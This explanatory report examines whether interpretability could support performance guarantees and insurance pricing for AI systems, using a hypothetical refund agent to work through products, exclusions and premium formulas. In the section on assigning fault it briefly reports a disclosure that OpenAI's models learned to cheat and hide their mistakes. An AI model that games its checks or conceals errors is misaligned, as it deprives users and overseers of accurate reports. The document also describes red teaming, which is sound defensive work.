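# Interpretability as a basis for performance guarantees and insurance pricing of AI systems

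## What does it mean to guarantee an AI system by understanding it?

AI insurance covers losses that AI systems cause. In 2022, for example, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the courts made the airline honour it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by people from insurers, universities and AI companies, uses the case to illustrate a common failure of AI agents. Agents are systems that plan and act with little or no human supervision.

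An insurer that covers an AI system's failures has to estimate in advance how often the system will fail and how much each failure will cost. It cannot do this by inspecting the system, because nobody knows in detail how a modern AI system arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work this out from the numbers inside the system. If it succeeded, developers might be able to guarantee how a system will perform, and insurers to price cover for its failures.

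Suppose a company runs an AI agent that handles 1 million refund requests a year. The agent makes an ordinary error once in 1,000 requests, and each error costs $50. It can also fail severely, for instance by giving fraudsters access to the company's accounts, which would cost $5 million. Nobody knows the probability p of a severe failure on any one request.

### Weights, activations and explanations

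The agent runs on a neural network, which is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A single unit might take two input numbers, multiply the first by 3 and the second by 4, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero. The 3 and the 4 are weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. For the inputs 2 and −1, the unit's output is 6 − 4 = 2. For −2 and 1, the total is negative, so the output is 0. These outputs are called activations, and they depend on the input. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. A small network with four layers of 256 units between input and output can have about 330,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

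Developers choose the arrangement of the layers, the training data and a training procedure, but they don't set these weights by hand. The procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs score well. In ordinary software, an auditor can find the line a programmer wrote to issue a refund, but the refund agent's network contains no such line because nobody wrote down a method for it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built". He writes that when one of them summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it picks one word over another.

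Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct a network's method from its weights and activations. In an early result on image networks, which Amodei recounts, researchers found a unit that responded to cars and traced how it combined signals from wheel-detecting units with other visual evidence. For the refund agent, a comparable explanation would identify the part of the network that distinguishes genuine receipts from forged ones, and which kinds of forgery it misses.

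Such an explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the network performs and not only its outputs. One way researchers test this is activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, say a request with a valid receipt and the same request without one, and copy some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the agent now approves the request without a receipt, the copied activations affect the decision. This is causal evidence, but only about one component and the inputs tested. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful or complete, and that they have dissected only toy models or small fragments of larger networks.

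### Guarantees and warranties

People use the word "guarantee" for both technical guarantees and performance warranties, which need to be distinguished here. A technical guarantee is a statement about a system's behaviour that someone has shown to hold under specified conditions, either with certainty or with a stated confidence. A performance warranty is a contract under which the seller pays the customer if the system misses a stated level of performance.

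A company can sell a warranty on a system that nobody understands. Suppose the refund agent's developer promises to reimburse every ordinary error. At one error per 1,000 requests, it will pay out about 1,000 times a year, or $50,000, which it can add to its fee. It needs to know the error rate but nothing about the network. Such products already exist, although Trout and colleagues expect them to make up a shrinking share of the insurance that expressly covers AI.

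The seller of a warranty or an insurance policy needs calibrated estimates, meaning that if it assigns a 1% chance of a payout to each of many contracts, about 1% of them should end in a payout. It does not necessarily need a proof, and some proofs would be useless to it. For example, a proof that p is at most 1 in 1,000 would be a valid technical guarantee, but it would still allow for 1,000 severe failures a year, at a total cost of $5 billion, and nobody would buy a policy priced on that basis. The insurer could instead price the policy using an unproved but calibrated estimate that p is close to 1 in 100 million.

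This makes the insurer's task somewhat easier than the engineer's. But an insurer checks whether its estimates are calibrated by watching payouts, and severe failures may be too rare to produce many. It also relies on its mistakes averaging out across customers, but according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the foundation models (large general models on which other businesses build their products) behind more than 80% of deployments. An insurer that misjudges one of those models misjudges many of its customers at once.

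### Tests, proofs and calculations from the weights

The single unit with weights 3 and 4 illustrates the different kinds of evidence we can have about a network. Suppose each of its two inputs is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone wants to know the unit's average output.

The obvious approach is to draw 10,000 pairs of inputs, run the unit on each, and average the results. The answer will be close to 2, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. This statistical bound from tests requires no access to the weights, and it holds for inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. If the refund agent handled 10,000 representative test requests without a severe failure, its developer could state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3 in 10,000. But p could still be 1 in 10,000, in which case severe failures would cost $500 million a year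 on average, or 1 in a billion, in which case they would cost $5,000.

A proof, by contrast, has no sampling error and no exceptions within its stated range. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the unit's output cannot exceed 3 + 4 = 7. But the proof doesn't show how often the output comes near 7, which is most of what an insurer wants to know.

We can also calculate the average directly from the weights, without running the unit on any inputs. A weighted sum of independent bell-curve inputs also follows a bell curve, here with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing its negative values with zero gives an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

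For one unit this calculation is exact. In a deeper network it becomes an approximation, because the activations after the first layer no longer follow a bell curve and the relationships among them soon become too numerous to track in full. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that carries only a summary from layer to layer: the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and some further terms that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. The result is a mechanistic estimate, a figure calculated from the weights instead of from sampled outputs, without a proof that it is right for the network in question.

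On networks with four layers of 256 units, these estimates beat sampling that used the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But those networks had random weights and their inputs followed a known mathematical distribution, whereas the refund agent has trained weights and receives whatever customers choose to write. Wu and colleagues' method also produces no explanation that a person could read. It uses the weights without identifying what any unit does, so "understanding" a network well enough to predict it may turn out to be different from being able to describe it.

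### From an estimate to a premium

A premium starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of each loss times its cost, summed over the policy period. For the refund agent, ordinary errors contribute $50,000 a year. Severe failures contribute 1 million × p × $5 million. If p is 1 in 100 million, that is another $50,000 a year, although a severe failure would happen only about once a century. If p is 1 in 1 million, they contribute $5 million a year. The price therefore depends almost entirely on p, which nobody knows.

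The insurer adds a loading to the expected loss to pay for uncertainty, capital, expenses and profit. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) gives an example in which AI reads mammograms and premiums are 20% to 24% above expected payouts. Because part of the loading is a charge for uncertainty, better evidence about p could lower the premium even if the best estimate of p stayed the same.

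Insurers also face adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Take two companies with refund agents, one with a p of 1 in a billion and one with a p of 1 in 10 million. Their expected losses are $55,000 and $550,000. An insurer that cannot distinguish them has to charge both at least the average, $302,500, which gives the safer company good reason not to buy. Systems that look alike can differ in risk. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models of similar age and ability. The results varied widely, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. The researchers found this difference by testing, so the example supports closer inspection in general more than interpretability in particular.

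Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A company with generous insurance might stop having staff review large refunds. Insurers limit this by making the customer bear part of each loss, or by requiring precautions as a condition of the policy.

### The argument and its advocates

Put together, the case for interpretability as a basis for insurance runs as follows:

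1. Researchers work out how the network computes its outputs.
2. They verify that their explanation is faithful.
3. From the explanation they derive a limit on the system's failures or a prediction of how often failures will occur. For the refund agent, this means a value for p.
4. The prediction remains accurate in use, when customers send requests that nobody anticipated and some of them are trying to cheat.
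5. An insurer turns the prediction into a premium.
6. The premium changes behaviour, because companies find that safer or better-understood systems cost less to insure.

An insurer can set a premium without the first three steps if it gets its estimate from another source. Trout and colleagues propose estimating the frequency of failures from performance evaluations, which test a system under the conditions expected in use, and the worst-case severity from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They would also charge lower premiums to customers who allow evaluators deeper access. Interpretability therefore has to contribute something that these tests do not, most likely information about rare, severe failures.

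The idea of using interpretability this way is older than the current market for AI insurance. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers and funders support interpretability research focused on risk assessment and auditing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says the field could provide greater assurance about how AI systems behave, once researchers have solved a long list of outstanding problems.

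Amodei makes the economic argument most directly. He writes that companies keep AI systems out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior" and a few mistakes could do great harm. Better interpretability could help set bounds on the possible errors. He adds that in some fields, such as mortgage assessment, the law requires an explanation for each decision, a separate obstacle that no error rate would remove.

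Amodei's essay offers no data on how much opacity reduces adoption. Trout and colleagues cite surveys that give him some support: about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. Yet company spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so the worry has not stopped adoption overall. Neither figure isolates high-stakes uses or shows whether companies would still hold back from an opaque system if they knew its error rate. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer, since he says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a competitive advantage. The company's stated goal is that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". That would help an insurer, but the insurer would still have to turn a list of detected problems into a probability of loss.

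*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) explicitly extends the argument to insurance. It proposes that developers design networks to be inspectable from the start, with tamper-proof logs that link each decision to the internal components behind it. Auditors and certification bodies could then repeat standard interventions on each new version of a model to check that those components still work the same way. Insurers could examine how robust the safety-critical components are, measure how much individual units mix unrelated concepts, and look for known patterns of deception.

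None of these measurements is a probability or a sum of money. An insurer told that the refund agent's units mix many concepts would not know whether to raise its estimate of p by 1% or a hundredfold, and Sengupta and colleagues do not test a method for converting such findings into probabilities or prices. They do acknowledge that current tools do not scale to the largest models, that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that audits could become "explanation theater", in which a persuasive story about a model creates false confidence in its safety. They suggest trying interpretability audits on medium-sized open models first.

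Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki do connect interpretability to a premium mathematically, but they use the word differently. In their model, a more transparent system helps human overseers catch a larger share of its errors before they cause harm, and the premium falls in proportion, so catching a fifth of the errors cuts it by a fifth. They assume the strength of this effect. It also depends on a person checking decisions as the system makes them, which a company that automates 1 million refund requests a year is presumably trying to avoid.

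## What does AI insurance cover today?

If the refund agent made an expensive mistake today, the company running it would probably turn first to its existing policies, which may not mention AI. Insurers use the term silent cover for insurance that neither names nor excludes AI losses and may therefore have to pay them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. The figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC sells an alternative to silent cover, so it has an interest in the number being large. It also employs Cristian Trout, lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

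Affirmative cover is insurance whose wording expressly includes losses caused by AI. Performance policies pay when a system misses an agreed target, liability policies pay when someone makes a claim against the policyholder, and endorsements add cover for AI losses to an existing policy.

### Silent cover and exclusions

Existing policies readily cover some AI losses. For example, if an AI-controlled machine injures a bystander, a general liability policy could cover the loss, according to *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper by Munich Re, a German reinsurer (an insurer of other insurers).

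The refund agent is a harder case. It might promise customers refunds they aren't entitled to, as Air Canada's chatbot did. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that cyber policies typically pay after a security incident or a data breach, and an invented promise is neither. A technology errors and omissions policy, which protects technology suppliers against claims from their clients, would help the agent's developer more than the company using it. The insurer Chubb expects many AI incidents to look like familiar claims for fraud, negligent advice or discrimination, which makes it harder to tell which of a company's policies should pay.

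Trout and colleagues argue that insurers haven't charged for this AI risk, and that customers may have to go to court to find out whether they are covered. Insurers also can't see how much of the risk they hold in total, and they learn little from the losses because these are spread across many lines of business.

Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard endorsements that let them exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The endorsements come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes policy forms used by much of the US market. The wording, which Trout and colleagues reproduce, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition includes both a program that drafts letters and an agent that pays out money, although the agent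 can do far more damage on its own.

Several large insurers have filed their own AI exclusions, including W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance. Insure Your Agent (2026), a vendor's blog and not the best authority on a rival's wording, describes Berkley's as an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies, covering any claim that arises from the use, deployment or development of AI. If that is right, it would apply to older systems that only classify transactions as well as to generative ones. It might also apply when a person was mostly at fault. Chubb suggests that brokers ask insurers whether their exclusions apply even when AI is only part of the cause.

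US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed so far, according to Trout and colleagues. Approval allows an insurer to use a form but doesn't mean the exclusion appears in every policy. But the law firm Fenwick says insurers are responding to the ambiguity more often with exclusions than with explicit cover. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover that exclusions remove, though Munich Re would benefit if they did.

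### A performance policy, step by step

Munich Re issued its first AI policy in 2018, for an anti-fraud model, and now sells performance cover under the name aiSure. One version pays the compensation that vendors owe under their performance warranties. Another covers companies' own losses from using AI, such as when a car maker's automated quality check lets faulty cars through. A third covers lawsuits, for example over discrimination.

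In March 2026 the insurer iTOO launched aiSure in South Africa, in partnership with Munich Re. In Moonstone's *When AI becomes the risk, who will insure it?* (2026), iTOO's managing director, Justin Naylor, explained how a policy would work for a bank that relies on AI to detect fraud. The bank and the developer first agree on a metric, in this case the share of fraudulent transactions that the model identifies. Underwriters examine the model's data, training and past performance, and then set a threshold. Naylor's example uses 98%, and a similar one in Munich Re's white paper uses 99%. If the model identifies a smaller share than the threshold, the insurer pays as the contract specifies.

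That basis can greatly affect the payout. Suppose the refund agent's developer guarantees no more than 1.2 errors per 1,000 requests, slightly worse than its record of 1 per 1,000. The agent then makes 1,500 errors in a year of 1 million requests. The measured shortfall is 0.3 per 1,000, or 300 errors. If the contract covers only the errors beyond the threshold, the insurer pays 300 × $50 = $15,000. If it covers every error once the agent has missed its target, the insurer pays $75,000. Munich Re's white paper describes the payout as "amounting to the losses incurred", which could mean either. Nobody has to sue in either case, since Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that its AI cover requires no legal liability.

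Someone also has to establish which decisions were wrong. Customers tell a bank about fraud that its model missed, but no one may ever discover that the refund agent accepted a forged receipt.

A policy like this works well for the agent's ordinary errors but poorly for its severe failures. One severe failure raises the year's count from 1,000 errors to 1,001, still far below the threshold, so the company would receive nothing towards its $5 million loss. Munich Re describes such insurance on its *aiSure* page as suited to "high frequency, low severity events" that add up to a large loss. A contract can set a stricter target, such as Munich Re's example of a guarantee that a model will catch every fraudulent transaction, with a payout if it misses one. But to guarantee the refund agent's developer against even one severe failure, an insurer would need to know something about p.

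The South African product also covers only non-malicious failures, according to IT-Online, and leaves attacks to cyber insurance. It covers only decisions that the AI makes on its own. If a person reviews or approves the output, iTOO leaves the mistake to professional indemnity insurance. The refund agent works alone, so it meets the second condition. But its severe failure involves both an AI error and fraudsters who exploit it, so a cyber insurer and a performance insurer could each argue that the other should pay.

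The sums insured are modest. The Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of cover with aiSure, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. iTOO is keeping its book of business small. "We know we can have losses. We don't know what they'll be," Naylor told Moonstone. He says that an insurer might start by carrying about 5% of the risk on a new product, with reinsurers taking the rest, and increase its share to 20% or even 50% as it gains experience.

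### Does the insurer look inside the model?

Munich Re's assessment of AI systems, as the company describes it, doesn't require access to a model's weights or activations. Munich Re first evaluates how the developer built the model and what could go wrong, such as unrepresentative training data or a poor process for monitoring and updates. This step includes a quantitative analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. Munich Re then uses historical performance data to estimate the likelihood of future underperformance. Its *AI Whitepaper* says that systems must pass this review to get cover. Munich Re calls its approach "model-agnostic" and says that it can insure any type of model. One of its examples is a university that uses a "black-box" system to screen applicants.

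Generative AI is harder to assess because there is often no single correct output to compare with. Munich Re therefore wants the evaluation to cover one specified task. It asks developers to limit the inputs, for example by restricting the topics users can ask about, and to define exactly what counts as a false or harmful answer. The tests should then cover the whole range of permitted inputs, or at least a representative sample. This would be possible for the refund agent's ordinary errors, but it is much less clear what a representative sample of fraudsters' future tricks would look like. Carrier Management (2024) reported the white paper's publication in February 2024, before most of the agents that companies now want to insure existed.

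For leaks of private data, Munich Re proposes simulating many attacks on the model and using their success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. This still tests the model from the outside. Munich Re also describes an approach that comes closer to a technical guarantee, which is to train the model with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to individual records so that the model's outputs reveal little about any one person, and it mathematically limits the probability of a leak. Munich Re says it can base a policy on the resulting probabilities if both parties agree to define a leak more narrowly than the law does.

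So insurers can already base a policy on a mathematical guarantee, at least in principle. The guarantee comes from how the developer trained the model rather than from interpretability, so nobody has to understand the resulting network.

### Liability cover from Armilla and AIUC

A liability policy is instead triggered by a claim from someone outside the company. Armilla, which also sells performance warranties, launched an AI liability policy in April 2025. It is a coverholder at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where many separate underwriters share risks, so it can issue policies on behalf of underwriters there. Armilla names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among its backers.

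According to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*, Armilla's policy pays legal costs and liabilities when an AI system's underperformance leads to damages. Underperformance includes failing to perform as intended, making critical errors and hallucinating. The insurer has to measure the harm to the other party, but the insurer and the buyer need not agree on an error rate. Armilla (2026) covers losses including wrong decisions by agents, misuse of the tools an agent controls, leaks of data without a security breach, damage to other people's property, and investigations under AI laws. Its buyers range from AI start-ups to large companies that use AI in their main operations. In January 2026 it raised its limit to $25 million per organisation.

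If the refund agent wrongly rejects thousands of valid requests and the customers sue, a policy of this kind might well pay. If the agent approves forged receipts instead, the company has lost its own money and no outsider has a claim. The same could be true of the $5 million severe failure, unless the fraudsters also took customers' money or data. A company with both a performance policy and a liability policy could therefore still have no cover for its worst case.

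AIUC sells liability insurance to AI vendors and their customers, and ties it to its own standard, AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). AIUC-1 turns broader frameworks such as the EU AI Act into more than 50 auditable controls on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Certification combines adversarial testing with an audit. BSI, the British standards body, audits the applicant's governance and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. The audit results determine whether a customer can get insurance and what it costs, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

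One argument for combining the roles of standard-setter and insurer is that whoever pays for failures has a reason to want audits that predict them. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to address the fire hazards of electrical equipment by testing and certifying products. But a company that sells certificates also has a reason to want its customers to pass. Passing AIUC-1 shows that the refund agent's operator has certain controls in place and that the agent did well enough in certain tests, which may indicate a lower p but doesn't provide a value for it.

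The highest limits on standalone AI policies are about $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues, who say the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much. They also describe current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow in coverage.

Most of the published figures come from the sellers. Armilla reports a limit of $25 million and says that more than 500 evaluations of AI systems inform its underwriting. iTOO says that "more than 100" prospective clients have approached it. None of these figures measures claims paid. A limit is the most that an insurer is willing to lose on one customer, and it gives little information about how often the insurer expects a loss that large.

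### Endorsements to existing policies

Many companies will get their AI cover through a change to a policy they already have. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, reports that insurers are extending cyber policies to AI-driven attacks and data leaks, and professional liability policies to errors in AI-generated content. The kind of event that triggers a policy usually stays the same, which means an attack or leak for cyber policies and a client's claim for professional liability policies.

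These extensions typically come with conditions or a sublimit, a lower cap that applies only to the added risk. If the refund company had a $10 million cyber policy with a $1 million sublimit for AI, it would have to pay at least $4 million of the loss from a severe failure itself. The Geneva Association also describes experiments with parametric triggers, which pay a preset amount when a specified AI failure occurs. This avoids disputes about the size of the loss, though the parties still have to agree that the failure occurred.

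CFC is one insurer adding explicit AI wording to its technology policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. In November 2026 Justin Camara, the new head of its US business, said brokers want clear answers on AI cover. Sellers (2026), in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*, also reports his view that AI is helping push risks into the excess and surplus market, where US insurers can cover unusual risks with more freedom over wording and price. More of the cover may then come from contracts whose terms vary between insurers.

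### The model's fault or the deployer's?

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had learned to cheat and hide their mistakes. Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026) said this made it more urgent for insurers to decide who pays when an AI system misbehaves. One answer is that the insurer of the company using the AI should not pay if the foundation model was at fault.

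Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses from hallucinations, outages and systemic defects in the foundation model, because many policyholders share the same few models and cannot prevent defects in them. They compare this exclusion to the limits insurers place on cover for business interruptions that start at a supplier.

This exclusion could remove much of the cover customers want. When an agent built on someone else's model invents a refund policy, the error usually comes from that model. Armilla's policy expressly covers losses from hallucinations, but adding this exclusion might remove that cover. Under the less drastic approach in Munich Re's white paper, the insurer may pause the cover or change the threshold or fee if the foundation model gets worse.

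The exclusion would also be hard to apply. Suppose the refund agent accepts a forged receipt and sends a fraudster a large payment. The model may have misread the receipt. But the company may also have told the agent to accept photographs without an order number, given it an outdated refund policy, or failed to cap the amount it could pay. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and documents it had, what the customer sent, and every action the agent took.

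With those logs, the investigator could rerun the request with the company's mistakes corrected. If the agent still accepts the forged receipt, the evidence points to the model. But the agent may answer the same request differently each time, so one rerun proves little, and the provider may have withdrawn the old version of the model. Both the model and the company may also be at fault, for example if the model misread the receipt but a sensible payment cap would have kept the loss to $50.

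Many companies don't have such records. An executive at the technology consultancy Mphasis told ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* that IT teams already have difficulty tracing the origin of an output that has passed through several systems. Trout and colleagues accept that without proper logs and controls, their exclusion would only move the uncertainty from the policy's wording to the claims process. Armilla advises buyers to ask whether a policy defines how to decide if a loss was "caused by AI" or lets the insurer decide after the loss.

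Chaucer and Armilla have tried to settle part of the problem in advance with a joint product, Vanguard AI. It launched in February 2026 with AI limits of $25 million or more alongside $10 million for cyber losses, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. Chaucer says that under predefined rules, its own policy pays for breaches, system outages and failures of technology services, and Armilla's pays for errors in the AI's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. These rules should help with the refund agent's overlap between fraud and AI error, but they don't determine whether the model or the deployer was at fault.

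Insurers also have to decide whether many similar errors count as one loss or several. Suppose the refund company must pay the first $1,000 of each loss, and a single defect causes 300 wrong refunds of $50. The insurer pays nothing if these are 300 separate losses, but $14,000 if they are one loss of $15,000. Policies often group "related" errors together, but it is hard to show that two errors are related when nobody knows how the system produced them. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts could specify the answer, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations that stem from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

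Interpretability could help in these disputes even if it never produced a value for p. Logs record the model's inputs and outputs. An explanation of the network might also show that the same faulty component accepted all 300 receipts, or that the model detected the forgeries but accepted them because the company's instructions overrode that detection. However, the provider of a proprietary model holds the weights and would have little reason to help prove that its product was to blame.

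## How do insurers calculate the premium?

A car insurer can price a new customer's policy from the claims that similar drivers made in earlier years. Roads, cars and drivers change slowly, so last year's accident rate is a good guide to next year's. Insurers of AI systems have few past claims to use, and companies may already have replaced the systems that caused those claims.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

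The length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, while claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. At that rate, an insurer working from year-old claims would be pricing agents that can handle tasks eight times as long as the agents in its data could.

Premiums based on old claims could be too high or too low. AIUC compared public reports of AI incidents from 2023 to 2025 with measures of how much people used the leading models. Incidents roughly doubled each year, but usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. An insurer that applied the 2023 rate to 2025 usage would have expected about five times as many incidents as were reported. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data are noisy and combine very different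 kinds of harm.

The largest losses, however, seem to be growing. In 2022 the typical case was Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements generated by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

Claims are especially uninformative about the refund agent's severe failures. If p were 1 in 1 million, the company would have one severe failure a year on average, but would still have a 5% chance of having none in three years. An insurer would therefore need three claim-free years before it could say with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1 million. By then the company would probably have changed the agent's model several times, and each change could have altered p.

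A hundred companies running identical agents would produce the same amount of evidence in 11 days, which is one argument for the shared incident database that Trout and colleagues propose. But two companies that use the same foundation model may give it different instructions, documents and payment caps, so p may differ between them.

A customer can also change the risk without changing the model. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki study systems that give each case a score and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In breast cancer screening, a lower threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A missed cancer can lead to a payment of nearly $1 million, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. A hospital that chooses the threshold with the best overall accuracy treats these errors as equally bad. In their mammography example, that choice made the average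 loss in the worst cases up to four times as high as it would be at the safest threshold. Past claims from other hospitals would mislead an insurer that didn't know which thresholds those hospitals had used.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki see an opportunity for insurers to write a required threshold into the contract, since an insurer can read a model's threshold but can't inspect a doctor's judgement. An agent built on a language model may have no single setting that an insurer could check and specify in this way.

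### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose a way to set prices with little claims history. Their schematic formula is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, based on the cost of a failure, its probability per use of the system, and how often people use the system. The next three adjust this figure for the system's features, the industry, and the risk that many customers have losses at once.

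The formula uses test results where an insurer would normally use claims data. Trout's employer, AIUC, already relies on such tests, so it would benefit if other insurers accepted them as a basis for pricing. The report gives no values for the three adjustment factors and doesn't check the formula against actual losses.

To estimate severity, insurers can often use cases that don't involve AI. A data leak costs about the same whether a chatbot or an employee caused it. For the worst cases, Trout and colleagues would use red teaming. Testers would try to make the refund agent reveal customers' data or grant access to the company's accounts, and the insurer would estimate the cost of the worst thing they achieved. Red teaming works well for finding bad outcomes but is weaker as an upper limit on losses, because fraudsters may later succeed where the testers failed.

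The insurer could estimate the probability from performance evaluations. It could give the refund agent several thousand realistic requests and count the errors, which would be enough to confirm a rate of about 1 in 1,000. Trout and colleagues argue that such tests improve on claims data because they measure the current version of this particular agent instead of an industry average.

Neither kind of test measures how often the refund agent's severe failure will occur in use. A performance evaluation measures how often the agent fails under expected conditions, but this failure requires an attacker. Red teaming includes attackers, but it doesn't measure how many the agent will meet in a year. Suppose testers succeed in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and real fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year. The company can then expect one severe failure every ten years, which corresponds to a p of 1 in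 10 million. If someone posts the method online and fraudsters make 100,000 attempts a year, the company can expect ten severe failures a year, even though the agent hasn't changed. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

Exposure is the easiest of the three to measure. Insurers commonly use a company's revenue or number of staff, but a large company might use AI only to summarise documents while a small one runs thousands of agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure usage directly, with data from the model provider, much as some motor insurers record how far a customer drives. If the refund company's requests rose from 1 million to 3 million during the year, its expected loss would triple, and an insurer that priced the policy on revenue might not notice.

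The system factor covers features that affect risk in ways that are hard to measure, such as how much the agent can do without approval. The insurer could also use it to give discounts for safeguards, but would need to avoid counting them twice, because a performance evaluation of the complete agent already reflects them. The sector factor raises the price where mistakes cost more or attract regulators' attention, so insuring an agent in financial services would cost more than insuring the same agent when it manages a shop's stock. Trout and colleagues consider the accumulation factor the most uncertain.

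### The refund agent's premium

Suppose the insurer applies a system factor of 0.9 because the refund agent has good safeguards, a sector factor of 1.2 because it pays out money, and an accumulation factor of 1.3 because it runs on a popular foundation model. The insurer wants a 20% profit margin. All these figures are invented.

If p is 1 in 10 million, severe failures contribute $500,000 a year to the expected loss and ordinary errors contribute $50,000. The three factors raise the total from $550,000 to $772,200. The insurer divides this by 1 − 0.2, rather than adding 20%, because its margin is a share of the premium. The resulting premium is $965,250, of which the insurer keeps 20%, or $193,050.

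The same calculation for other values of p gives very different prices:

| p | Severe failures | Expected loss per year | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | one a year | $5,050,000 | $8,862,750 |
| 1 in 10 million | one in 10 years | $550,000 | $965,250 |
| 1 in 100 million | one in 100 years | $100,000 | $175,500 |

Uncertainty about one rare event therefore moves the price fiftyfold. The three adjustment factors together change it by only 40%.

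An insurer that doesn't know which row applies can't safely charge the middle price. If it considers the three values of p equally likely, their average is 3.7 in 10 million and the premium is about $3.3 million, because the highest value makes up most of the average. Evidence that ruled out only that value would cut the premium by 83%, to about $570,000.

Interpretability would have to narrow p in this way to be useful for pricing. Even a complete and correct explanation of the refund agent's network would not change the $3.3 million premium if it left the three values equally likely.

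The insurer can also protect itself without learning anything about p by limiting what it pays. If it covers only the first $500,000 of each severe failure, the premium at 1 in 1 million falls from $8,862,750 to $965,250, but the company then bears the other $4.5 million each time. The company would do better to change the agent so that fraudsters could never take more than $500,000, which would reduce the premium just as much and leave no uninsured loss.

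Insurers have priced rare disasters with very little data before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of operating a reactor. A government report from the period put the rate at one in 20,000 years, fifty times lower. A later study found that the insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to the insurers' engineers and their thorough inspections of power plants. This is encouraging for interpretability because it suggests that close inspection can partly make up for a lack of claims data. But nobody yet knows what each part of the refund agent's network does, whereas an engineer inspecting a reactor knows what each pump and valve is for.

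### Paying for the worst years

If p is 1 in 10 million, the insurer expects to pay an average of $550,000 a year, but it must be able to pay $5 million in a year with a severe failure. It needs capital for this, and the investors who provide it want a return. Trout and colleagues' formula has no separate term for this cost, although an insurer could include some of it in the margin or the accumulation factor.

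Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki include a charge for the insurer's cost of capital, following a method from Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers. They start with the expected payouts plus a loading. They then subtract the expected loss from the average loss in the worst cases, multiply the difference by the insurer's cost-of-capital rate, and add the result to the premium.

For the refund agent, the worst cases could be the worst 5% of years. A severe failure happens in about 10% of years, so each of those worst years has at least one. The average loss in them is about $5.5 million, about $5 million more than the expected loss. If investors want a 10% return, holding that $5 million as capital costs about $500,000 a year, nearly as much as the expected loss.

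This applies to an insurer with only one policy. An insurer with many independent policies needs less capital for each, because many of them are unlikely to produce large losses in the same year.

### Pricing from an agent's logs

Another possible source of evidence is the log of an agent's actions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) uses such logs to price each task separately. It argues against pricing the model alone, because an action that is harmless on a test system could be disastrous at a bank.

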